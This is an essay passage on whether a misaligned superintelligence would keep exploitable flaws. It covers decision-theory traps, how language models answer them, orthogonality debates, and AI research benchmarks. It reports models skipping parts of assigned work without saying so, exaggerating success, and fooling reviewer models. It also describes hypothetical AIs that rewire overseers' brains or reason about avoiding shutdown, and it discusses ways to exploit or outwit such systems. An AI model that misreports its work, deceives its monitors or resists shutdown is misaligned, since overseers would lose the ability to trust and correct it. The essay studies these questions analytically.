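Being hard to predict would protect a causal reasoner only if it were completely unpredictable. If the seller is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make about 5 cents per sale, while the buyer again expects a profit. People are rarely that unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, out of about 2.2 million. A program is even easier to predict if the seller has its source code,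 because she can run it.

A fair coin helps more, since an agent that chose by an unpredictable coin toss in Casper's game would actually win $1 a round on average. But a causal reasoner never strictly prefers to toss the coin, because it never expects more from the toss than from the better of the two boxes. The seller might also watch for coins and empty both boxes when she sees one.

### The Sleeping Beauty bets

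The next trap requires memory loss but no predictor, and the person offering the bets knows nothing the victim doesn't. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

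"Halfers" answer one half, because the coin was fair and she always expected to wake up. "Thirders" answer one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. A halfer who reasons causally loses on Casper's bets, which come from earlier philosophers.

On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that costs her $13 on heads and pays $16 on tails. It is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. Each time she wakes, she gets the chance to take another bet, which pays $11 on heads and costs $9 on tails. As a halfer she values it at ½ × 11 − ½ × 9 = $1. As a causal reasoner she considers only the bet in front of her, since accepting it now doesn't cause her to accept it on any other day. So she always accepts. But if the coin lands tails, she accepts twice:

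heads: −13 + 11 = −$2

tails: 16 − 9 − 9 = −$2

She loses $2 either way. An evidential halfer would reject the second bet because she will presumably make the same choice on both days, so tails would cost her $18. A causal thirder would also reject it, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

Conitzer designed a trap for evidential reasoners too. This time Beauty always wakes twice. One coin determines whether her room on Monday is black or white, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour from Monday's. On Sunday she accepts a bet that pays $22 if Tuesday's room is grey and costs $20 if it is the opposite colour. Whenever she wakes in a black or white room, she can take another bet, which costs $24 if Tuesday's room is grey and pays $9 if it is the opposite colour. Waking in a black or white room makes "opposite" two-thirds likely. Since she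 would accept in both rooms if she accepts in one, she values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = $4 and takes it. She then loses $2 on grey (22 − 24) and $2 on opposite (−20 + 9 + 9). Halfers and thirders both lose this way, because the number of awakenings is the same however the coins land. A causal reasoner counts only one $9 prize, values the bet at −$2, and refuses.

These experiments would be easier to run on software than on a person, because an operator could restart a program from a saved copy with no memory of the previous run. Casper warns, though, that an AI would have to believe it might wake several times, and that deceiving it about this could have unpredictable effects.

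### Waiting forever

The procrastination paradox needs only a reward that grows while the agent waits, not prediction or memory loss. Suppose an agent has a reservoir of something it values, which doubles every day but takes one unit a day to maintain. The agent can drain it once, whenever it likes. If it has 10 units today, it does better to wait for 20 tomorrow, and then for 40 the day after. Waiting another day is always better, so an agent that thinks it has infinitely many days never drains the reservoir and gets nothing from it, while losing one unit a day to maintenance forever.

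Casper also gives a gambling version. An agent starts with $2 and may quit with its winnings at any point. If it tosses a coin instead, heads multiplies the winnings by some number greater than 2, say 3. Tails on toss number *k* wipes out the winnings and costs the agent another *k* dollars. The first toss is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 1 = $2.50, which is better than quitting with $2, and later tosses are better still. Planning to toss ten times and then quit is worth about $113, nearly all of it from a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning $118,098. But an agent that never quits will eventually see tails, and loses

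1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = $2

on average. A careless calculation gives this plan an infinite value, because it counts ever larger winnings that the agent never stops to collect.

No best plan exists in either game. Any plan to stop is worse than a plan to stop slightly later, and the plan never to stop is the worst. An agent can avoid this problem by choosing a reasonable stopping point and keeping to it, or by having goals that it can almost completely satisfy, so that further doublings hardly matter. An opponent would also have to convince the agent that the rewards could grow without limit, which would be hard in a finite world.

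### Why training might produce these habits

Casper thinks that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that work, could produce several of these habits without anyone intending it. Many of the standard algorithms learn a value function, an estimate of how good it is to be in a given situation. Leaving out the averaging over chance, it has the form

*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s*′)

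where *s* is the current situation, *s*′ is the next one, *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation therefore depends only on rewards from now on.

Crediting an action only with the rewards that follow it fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent that sees both $1 million and $1,000 gets more from that point onward by taking both. A predictor who knows this won't put the million there, so the agent only ever sees the $1,000. It would have done better as the kind of agent that leaves the $1,000 behind, but its value function leaves out rewards that depended on what kind of agent it was. An algorithm that credits each action with the reward from the whole episode, including rewards received before the action, can learn to leave the $1,000.

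The equation can also make an agent procrastinate. If γ is 0.9 and a reward doubles at every step, each step of waiting multiplies its discounted value by 1.8. Discounting stops the agent from waiting forever only if the reward grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it.

According to Casper, whether an agent learns to reason causally or evidentially depends on what it learns from. An agent that learns only from its actual winnings in Newcomb's problem finds that taking one box pays better. If it also learns by imagining what the other choice would have won with the same money in the boxes, taking both always looks $1,000 better. Casper cites a mathematical result that value-learning agents can fail to settle on any policy in such problems, or settle on a bad one.

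This makes it plausible that some of these flaws would arise by default, the part of Casper's view that Yudkowsky has most reason to resist. It is much less clear that they would survive in a system that can think about its own choices. A superintelligence wouldn't have to act on what its training algorithm taught it about boxes. It could work out that the predictor game always loses money and stop playing. Casper concedes that some Achilles heels might disappear once a system learned of them, perhaps by reading his paper, and that most would not automatically pass to a successor. He marks four of the nine candidates, including the Sleeping Beauty assumptions and the refusal to guess, as being at particular risk of instability. He also sees no reason for an AI to follow one decision theory everywhere, so an opponent would have to test for a flaw instead of assuming it.

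### Whether they are weaknesses at all

Calling these habits weaknesses also assumes that we know the right answers, and philosophers disagree about several of them. Casper judges a decision theory by whether an agent that wants to maximise utility would commit to it in advance. By that standard, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is a mistake. But *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports a survey of philosophers in which about 31% favoured taking both boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer.

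Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. A different imaginary predictor could pay a million dollars to everyone who reasons causally, and nobody would take that as evidence for causal reasoning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues from the transparent version, in which you can see the million. Taking both boxes would get you the million and another $1,000, so he finds it strange to call leaving the $1,000 behind rational. The debate is still active. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that knowing the consequences of a choice in advance creates no new problems for causal decision theory, and the philosophy journal Ergo has published a new argument for the theory, *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*.

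The causal reasoner's choice is harder to defend in the predictor game than in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem it still gains $1,000, whereas in the predictor game it gives up money it could have kept. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their game around this difference, partly because it gives other people a reason to set the trap. A defender of causal decision theory can still answer that such a predictor is impossible or irrelevant, that the loss is acceptable, or that the theory needs a small repair. But an agent that wants money and pays 20 cents to avoid an offer it could refuse for free seems to be making a mistake by its own standards.

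Evidential reasoning has a similar problem. Casper's example is a gene that causes both a painful disorder and a love of bananas. Eating a banana is harmless, but it is evidence of having the gene, so a simple evidential reasoner refuses the banana. (The usual version, called the smoking lesion problem, uses smoking and cancer instead of bananas and the disorder.) A more careful evidential reasoner notices that it already craves the banana. Given the craving, eating the banana would add no further evidence of the gene, so it may as well eat.

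That defence fails when the correlation is perfect, as in a puzzle called XOR blackmail. An honest and perfect predictor writes to tell you that either you will send $100 or you have a hidden illness, but not both. Paying would be evidence that you are healthy, so an evidential reasoner pays, even though paying has no effect on whether you are ill. Other agents might learn to get money from it repeatedly by sending more such letters.

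Each theory therefore avoids some of these traps but not others. Causal reasoners lose the predictor game whether they are halfers or thirders, and evidential reasoners of both kinds lose the bets with the coloured rooms. This is probably the best argument for Casper's hypothesis, since a machine that rigidly followed either theory would have a weakness. But a machine wouldn't have to follow either one rigidly. People who have never settled on a decision theory can see that these bets lose money, and they turn them down.

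### Language models on the same problems

Casper tried the dilemmas on GPT-4 in 2023 and described the results in *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*. The model gave up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, paid the blackmailer, gave the halfer answer to a version of Sleeping Beauty, and agreed to lose utility forever in a procrastination game. It also fell for the two envelopes problem, and made an arithmetic error in its answer (24/100 = 6). It failed Newcomb's problem only after a handful of attempts, and answered the version with transparent boxes correctly twice before failing. The dilemmas based on Löb's theorem didn't work as Casper intended, because GPT-4 couldn't follow the logic well enough to be misled by it.

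Probably none of these were Achilles heels. GPT-4 made an evidential mistake when it refused to smoke and a causal one when it took both boxes, so no consistent habit could explain both. Regenerating an answer until it is wrong also doesn't show how often the model errs. A commenter asked whether GPT-4 had fallen for the tricks or had only produced likely text, and Casper agreed that it was probably best described as a predictor, not an agent.

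Newer models do much better on the familiar problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about them, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about what the model itself would choose. Models that answered more of the factual questions correctly also tended to prefer evidential answers to causal ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models, and finds that both accuracy and the preference for evidential answers increase when a model has more computing power to think with.

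In an informal test in early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* asked seven leading models single questions. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. When the Newcomb prize was cut from $1,000,000 to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so even an evidential reasoner should switch. Grok calculated the same averages as DeepSeek but still took one box, which looks more like repeating a famous answer than applying a stable decision theory.

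Anthropic's results suggest that its models may not be evidential reasoners. Mythos 5 often mentions functional decision theory, a proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results across every place that procedure is used. This theory usually gives the same answer as evidential decision theory, but not in XOR blackmail, where an agent following it refuses to pay. In 12 transcripts, Mythos 5 concluded that the two theories disagreed, and it followed the functional one in 10. In one of these, it refused to pay a blackmailer of the kind that had fooled GPT-4. But it also recognised the puzzle, named the paper it came from and worked out the expected answer, so the transcript is weak evidence of what it would do with a real blackmailer.

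Models may still make mistakes on disguised versions. Emery Cooper reviewed the questions on which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't always give the evidential answer. Cooper thinks evidential and functional decision theory agree on 13 of them, so a preference for the functional theory can't explain why the model departed from the evidential answer there. In one of the 13, a variant of the smoking lesion problem, both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking, but the model chose to abstain.

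Choices in games are more informative than opinions about puzzles. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. When the other player is a copy, this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation beginning somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, treating even a perfect match as a separate player whose choice it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, at a similarity of 80%, and never cooperated above that. (Each figure comes from only ten samples.)

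The same experiments point to a weakness that an opponent might be able to exploit. Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models they tested still responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An opponent who persuaded such a model that the two of them reasoned alike could then defect and take the larger payoff. A more careful model would check where the score came from, so this flaw seems easier to fix than a committed causal reasoner's problem with the predictor game.

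Further training may not keep pushing models in the same direction. Anthropic notes an argument that reinforcement learning could favour causal reasoning, because many of its algorithms select actions that cause high reward. A later system might then be vulnerable to the predictor game, even though today's models mostly take one box.

### Errors at the edge of ability

In January 2025, a writer using the name juggins argued that any learner makes errors at the edge of its ability. This reason to expect mistakes doesn't depend on paradoxes or on anyone implanting a delusion. A chess student who stops giving away her queen starts to lose endgames instead, and she improves partly by losing them. A superintelligence, however capable, would presumably also make mistakes as long as it kept attempting things it hadn't mastered.

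The argument gives convincing reasons to expect errors but doesn't establish a lasting weakness. Each mistake may disappear as the AI improves, and new ones may appear in areas that people understand even less. To predict the new mistakes, people would usually have to know more than the AI about the subject it was struggling with. They could know more where they have long experience and the AI has little, such as in running a secret organisation or fighting a war. An AI trying to overpower humanity would have few chances to rehearse, so it might be working at the edge of its ability when a mistake would do it the most harm. People could benefit from such a mistake without having foreseen it, but they couldn't plan on it.

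## The view that a misaligned AI would be too flawed to become superintelligent

Yudkowsky and Casper disagree about which flaws a superintelligence would keep, but both assume that a misaligned AI could become superintelligent. Some critics doubt this, arguing that whatever confusion makes such an AI dangerous would also make it incompetent. If they are right, nobody needs to look for exploitable weaknesses, because the AI's bad judgement would hold it back long before it could threaten anyone.

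### The nanny with the dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) responds to a common story about AI risk. In the story, programmers instruct a powerful AI to make people happy, and it works out that the easiest way is to put everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, whether they like it or not. Loosemore points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this. He finds it odd to call the same proposal superintelligent when it comes from a machine.

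Loosemore argues that the story only works if the AI treats its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Many of its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be off, and limited computing power forces it to cut short its search for the best plan. When its own programmers tell it that the drip is a mistake, it has excellent evidence that its reasoning has failed. Loosemore doesn't believe that a coherent mind could know all this and still go ahead with the plan.

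The best part of the argument is in a longer version, Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. It argues that an AI that ignores overwhelming evidence against putting people on a dopamine drip has presumably been making the same kind of mistake since its "childhood", and so would never learn enough to outsmart humanity. If someone had asked it for a safe bridge and it had built one with a wall across each end, so that nobody could get on and fall off, nobody would worry about it taking over the world.

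Loosemore also considers the obvious safeguard of making the AI check with its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it didn't check with them first. That is a good question about an AI that wants permission, but it has less force against one that wants to maximise the programmers' approval, because rewiring their brains would be a very effective way to get it.

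The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a shorter version of the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He calls the stories about dopamine drips and paperclips self-refuting because they require an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but still wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker considers understanding what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence. He says a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter into the air only in a television comedy.

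Earlier in the same article, though, Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is explaining why a clever machine needn't want to dominate anyone. The same reasoning implies that a clever machine could understand what its makers meant without wanting it, just as a good con artist understands what the victim wants without wanting to provide it.

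### Any level of intelligence, almost any goal

Pinker's remark about goals comes close to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph.) Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. For example, a superb planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

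Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at getting what he wants. Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in choosing means to its ends in every domain, which would allow for weaknesses like those Casper describes.

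The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the mere possibility and then use it in a way that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. This criticism seems fair, but showing that a misaligned superintelligence is possible is enough to answer someone who thinks it is a contradiction in terms.

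Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for Bostrom's narrow kind of intelligence. They object to how it fits into the larger argument, which they set out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

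They think the first premise needs general intelligence, the sort people have, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. (Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark.)

Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An ordinary chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about more than the game and recognize that it plays better with more computers and can't play at all if somebody turns it off. People who can reason this way can also question the goal itself, as when an adult lets a child win because winning isn't the point. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot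 win at Go if I am turned off" but can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no good reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a superintelligence could consider whether its goal was the best one to have. But it would need a standard to judge by, and until it changes its goal, the only standard it has is the goal itself. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always its current one.

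Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximizer agrees because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three claims were all true: objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical that all three hold, but he concedes that his argument is slightly circular because it assumes that a goal like maximizing paperclips can be stable. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave the first a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the earlier ones held, would give all three together a 12.5% chance.

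Even if all three are true, they do little to support Loosemore's claim that misalignment would keep an AI from becoming highly intelligent. Müller and Cannon's argument suggests that high intelligence would lead an AI to reconsider its bad goals. An AI that changed its goals this way might become safer, but it wouldn't become easier to outwit.

### A misunderstood goal and an unwanted one

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, agrees with him that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky holds it. In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the AI understands its programmers' protests and realises that they now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake. It carries on because its goal is to produce happiness as its code defines it, and the code doesn't mention what the programmers had in mind. People in this debate sometimes describe the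 AI as a genie that knows what you meant and doesn't care. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that Bostrom gives the same answer, that the AI knows what you meant but its goal is to make you smile.

So an AI might put people on the drip because it wants whatever its programmers meant by "happy" but is wrong about what that was, or because it knows what they meant and wants something else. In the expected utility formula given earlier, an AI that misunderstands has a fault in Cr, its beliefs about the world. An AI with an unwanted goal has a U that people would never have chosen, but its Cr may be flawless.

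Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose an AI wants to do what people meant and is 90% sure that they meant the drip. Then they protest furiously. The AI thinks there was a 1% chance of such protests if people did mean the drip, and a 95% chance if they didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they meant it falls to

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 9%

and the AI should put the drip away. If it went ahead anyway, it would be reasoning terribly, and Loosemore would be right to doubt that it could have mastered anything difficult. An AI with an unwanted goal can do the same sum, get the same 9%, and go ahead without making any mistake. What people meant has no place in its U. It cares about the protests only because somebody might try to pull out the tubes.

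*Superintelligence 12* compares two mistakes you could make with a GPS device. If you type in the wrong address, it will guide you competently to the wrong place, but if you wire it incorrectly, it probably won't work at all. Loosemore's argument is strong only to the extent that a bad goal is like bad wiring rather than a wrong address.

Loosemore didn't accept this reply. In the later discussion, he said that by infallibility he meant sticking to a literal reading of a goal despite massive evidence that the planned action is inconsistent with that goal. One commenter suggested calling this "goal infallibility", since an AI could be humble about all its beliefs and still not regard its goal as something that could be mistaken. If the goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a sample as closely as possible, no argument about true happiness will show the AI that it has misread the goal.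 Another commenter objected that not every design has to have a fixed goal. That is true, and an AI built to treat its goals as open to correction might well respond to protests as Loosemore expects. But someone would have to succeed in building in that openness before the AI was clever enough to help.

A misunderstanding can also turn into an unwanted goal. Early in training, an AI may have only a crude idea of what its makers want, and further training may turn that idea into the AI's own goal. Understanding its makers properly later would not change that goal. The goal would have come from an error of reasoning, but the finished system need not still make that error.

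Loosemore's argument has force against an AI that still misunderstands what people want, though even there it may prove less than he hopes. A bad bridge falls down, which gives its engineer clear feedback, but it is much harder to find out that you are wrong about happiness. Many excellent engineers misjudge what other people would like, and an AI might similarly be confused about human values but quite reliable about engineering. If it sincerely wanted to do what people meant, they could explain its mistake to it, which is much easier than exploiting the mistake.

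### Which kind of mistake language models make

The researcher at Redwood Research who complained about cheating also describes cases that help separate the two causes. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 had to do a small research project that involved reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse" (the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A") and testing various other things. Its instructions were to work on its own and be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its output. Yet when the researcher asks a model that has stopped early whether it completed the full instructions, it typically admits right away that it didn't. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem.

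A model that can readily say what it left out probably understood the request, but it is less clear that it was pursuing some other goal. The researcher doubts that the model has coherent misaligned goals, and suspects that training rewarded work that looked finished, which left the model with a mix of habits and an ability to make excuses. The quick admission also doesn't prove that the model was aware of the omission when it stopped, since the question may have prompted it to check. The best description may be that the model understands the request, has no competing plan, and has learned to act as if the aim were to look finished.

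Some of this supports Loosemore. The researcher finds that runs where models cheat and exaggerate accomplish less but look better. Models that review other models' work can be surprisingly easy to fool, and occasionally accept a false claim of success even when told to look for that exact kind of cheating. A team of AIs that fool one another like this will waste a lot of effort.

But according to the childhood argument, an AI with such a flaw would show it everywhere and never become very capable. In the researcher's experience, the trouble arises mostly on large, difficult or hard-to-check work, and much less when a person works closely with the model on typical programming tasks. That makes sense if training is the cause, because training doesn't reward skipping a step when an automatic test will catch it. Loosemore also expected the danger to come from rigid, logic-based designs. He thought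 that systems more like brains, which settle on an action by balancing huge numbers of weak constraints, would be inherently stable. Language models still cheat, even though they are neural networks and so closer to the design he preferred.

The researcher estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks similarly close to the limit of what the models can do. They thought similar misalignment was very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree. If so, misalignment might hold an AI back mainly in work that people can barely judge, and the AI could still become superhuman at much of the rest.

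## The view that a misaligned AI could fail at designing AI

People can barely judge much of the work involved in designing AI, so this is one of the areas where a powerful system is more likely to stay weak. On this view, a misaligned AI might be very good at hacking, persuasion or engineering and still be unable to design a better AI.

A misaligned AI building a successor has to make it both more capable and faithful, meaning that the successor pursues its builder's goals. The AI could be very good at the first task and very bad at the second, which is arguably the position of AI companies today.

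### Skill in one field without skill in another

An AI system could be superhuman at most things but unable to train another system. Being intelligent doesn't require knowing how to build an intelligence, and humans were intelligent for a very long time before any of them had any idea how to build one. Since people do the training, a system could become superhuman in other areas without learning how to do it.

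Such a gap would be surprising in AI design, though. AI design consists largely of programming and mathematics, where training has worked especially well because a computer can check the answers. Companies are also trying hard to automate it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A gap would be less surprising in a skill that attracts little investment, such as judging sheepdog trials.

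But a researcher also has to decide which ideas are worth trying, design experiments that could prove an idea wrong, and recognise dead ends. No program can mark that work, so any lasting gap in an AI's ability to design AI is most likely to be there.

### What AI could do in AI research by late 2026

METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

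Models did much worse when METR gave them tasks that required judgement. In one task they had to design new evaluations, the tests that developers use to measure an AI's abilities. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review article. Without good tests, an AI that designs other AIs can't tell whether its new system is better than the old one.

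OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents (AI systems that work on their own) succeed at tasks from the company's researchers. Between March and October, their success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for specific tasks with the broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

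| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

An agent working alone would need to do several of these tasks in a row. If its chances of success at each task were independent, it would launch a training run, monitor it and write the software to run the resulting model only about 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25). The true figure may well be higher because the agent could retry after a failure, but being bad at any one task matters more when nobody is there to help.

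METR's 27-hour figure may seem inconsistent with the performance of OpenAI's agents, which fail more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks are misleading. At an 80% success rate, he finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the task length supported by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length supported by Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messy.

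That is probably a large part of it. The internal figures are also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain some of the improvement. The figures could also understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the agents get better.

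The same article describes where the ideas for OpenAI's recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Other researchers complained that agents lack research taste, though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

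In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe testing agents on the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. They chose unpublished papers so that the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts.

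The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They also ran AI reviews of their own work, which raised many of the objections the experts later made, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their budget for calling AI models unspent.

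The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that they are known for taking a side in the debate over self-improving AI. A commenter added that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, may have come from the software around the model rather than the model, in which case better software could fix them without a better AI.

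Agents have also had trouble improving things that people have already improved a great deal. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since 2024 the volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each model could spend up to $10,000, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 of human effort would buy roughly 4%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

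### Why slow parts matter

Although agents fail at much of this work, AI already seems to be speeding up research a lot. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but this estimate is very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmarks behind the estimate cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Most of the help came from AI assisting people. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

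A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how a huge speed-up for individuals could be compatible with a modest one for the company. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If half the work goes 12 times as fast, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85. That this is so close to METR's estimate is partly luck, since nobody knows what *p* is. But it shows why a system that is brilliant at writing code and poor at choosing experiments might improve itself only slowly. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace if the other half of the work stayed the same. A reader makes a similar point in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's code output. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work used to take half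 of everyone's time, cheaper coding can't more than double the amount of useful code.

Forecasts for the next few years differ largely on whether the slow parts of AI research will stay slow. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that progress on checkable tasks alone will lead to explosive improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi sees no clear bottlenecks and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) less than a year away. METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to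 tell exactly how much.

AI abilities are uneven in late 2026, but that is a weak reason to expect a superintelligence to have the same gap between its judgement and its other abilities. Agents' success rates on the longer OpenAI tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Anyone who expects the gap to last needs to explain why judgement would stay bad while other abilities improved.

### Philosophy and other work with little feedback

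One possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's outputs. A test can show within seconds whether a program works, but no such test exists for a theory of personal identity. If trainers reward arguments that human judges like, the model learns to make persuasive arguments, which may be wrong. If they train it to imitate philosophers instead, it will learn their mistakes along with their skills.

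According to a reply in *George Adams's Shortform*, a core part of the writer Wei Dai's view is that a powerful AI that followed wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of what is valuable. The reply adds that not everyone on the site agrees with him. His worry makes sense only if an AI can be both powerful and philosophically confused. That seems possible, since a system can learn to design power stations from feedback that contains no information about ethics.

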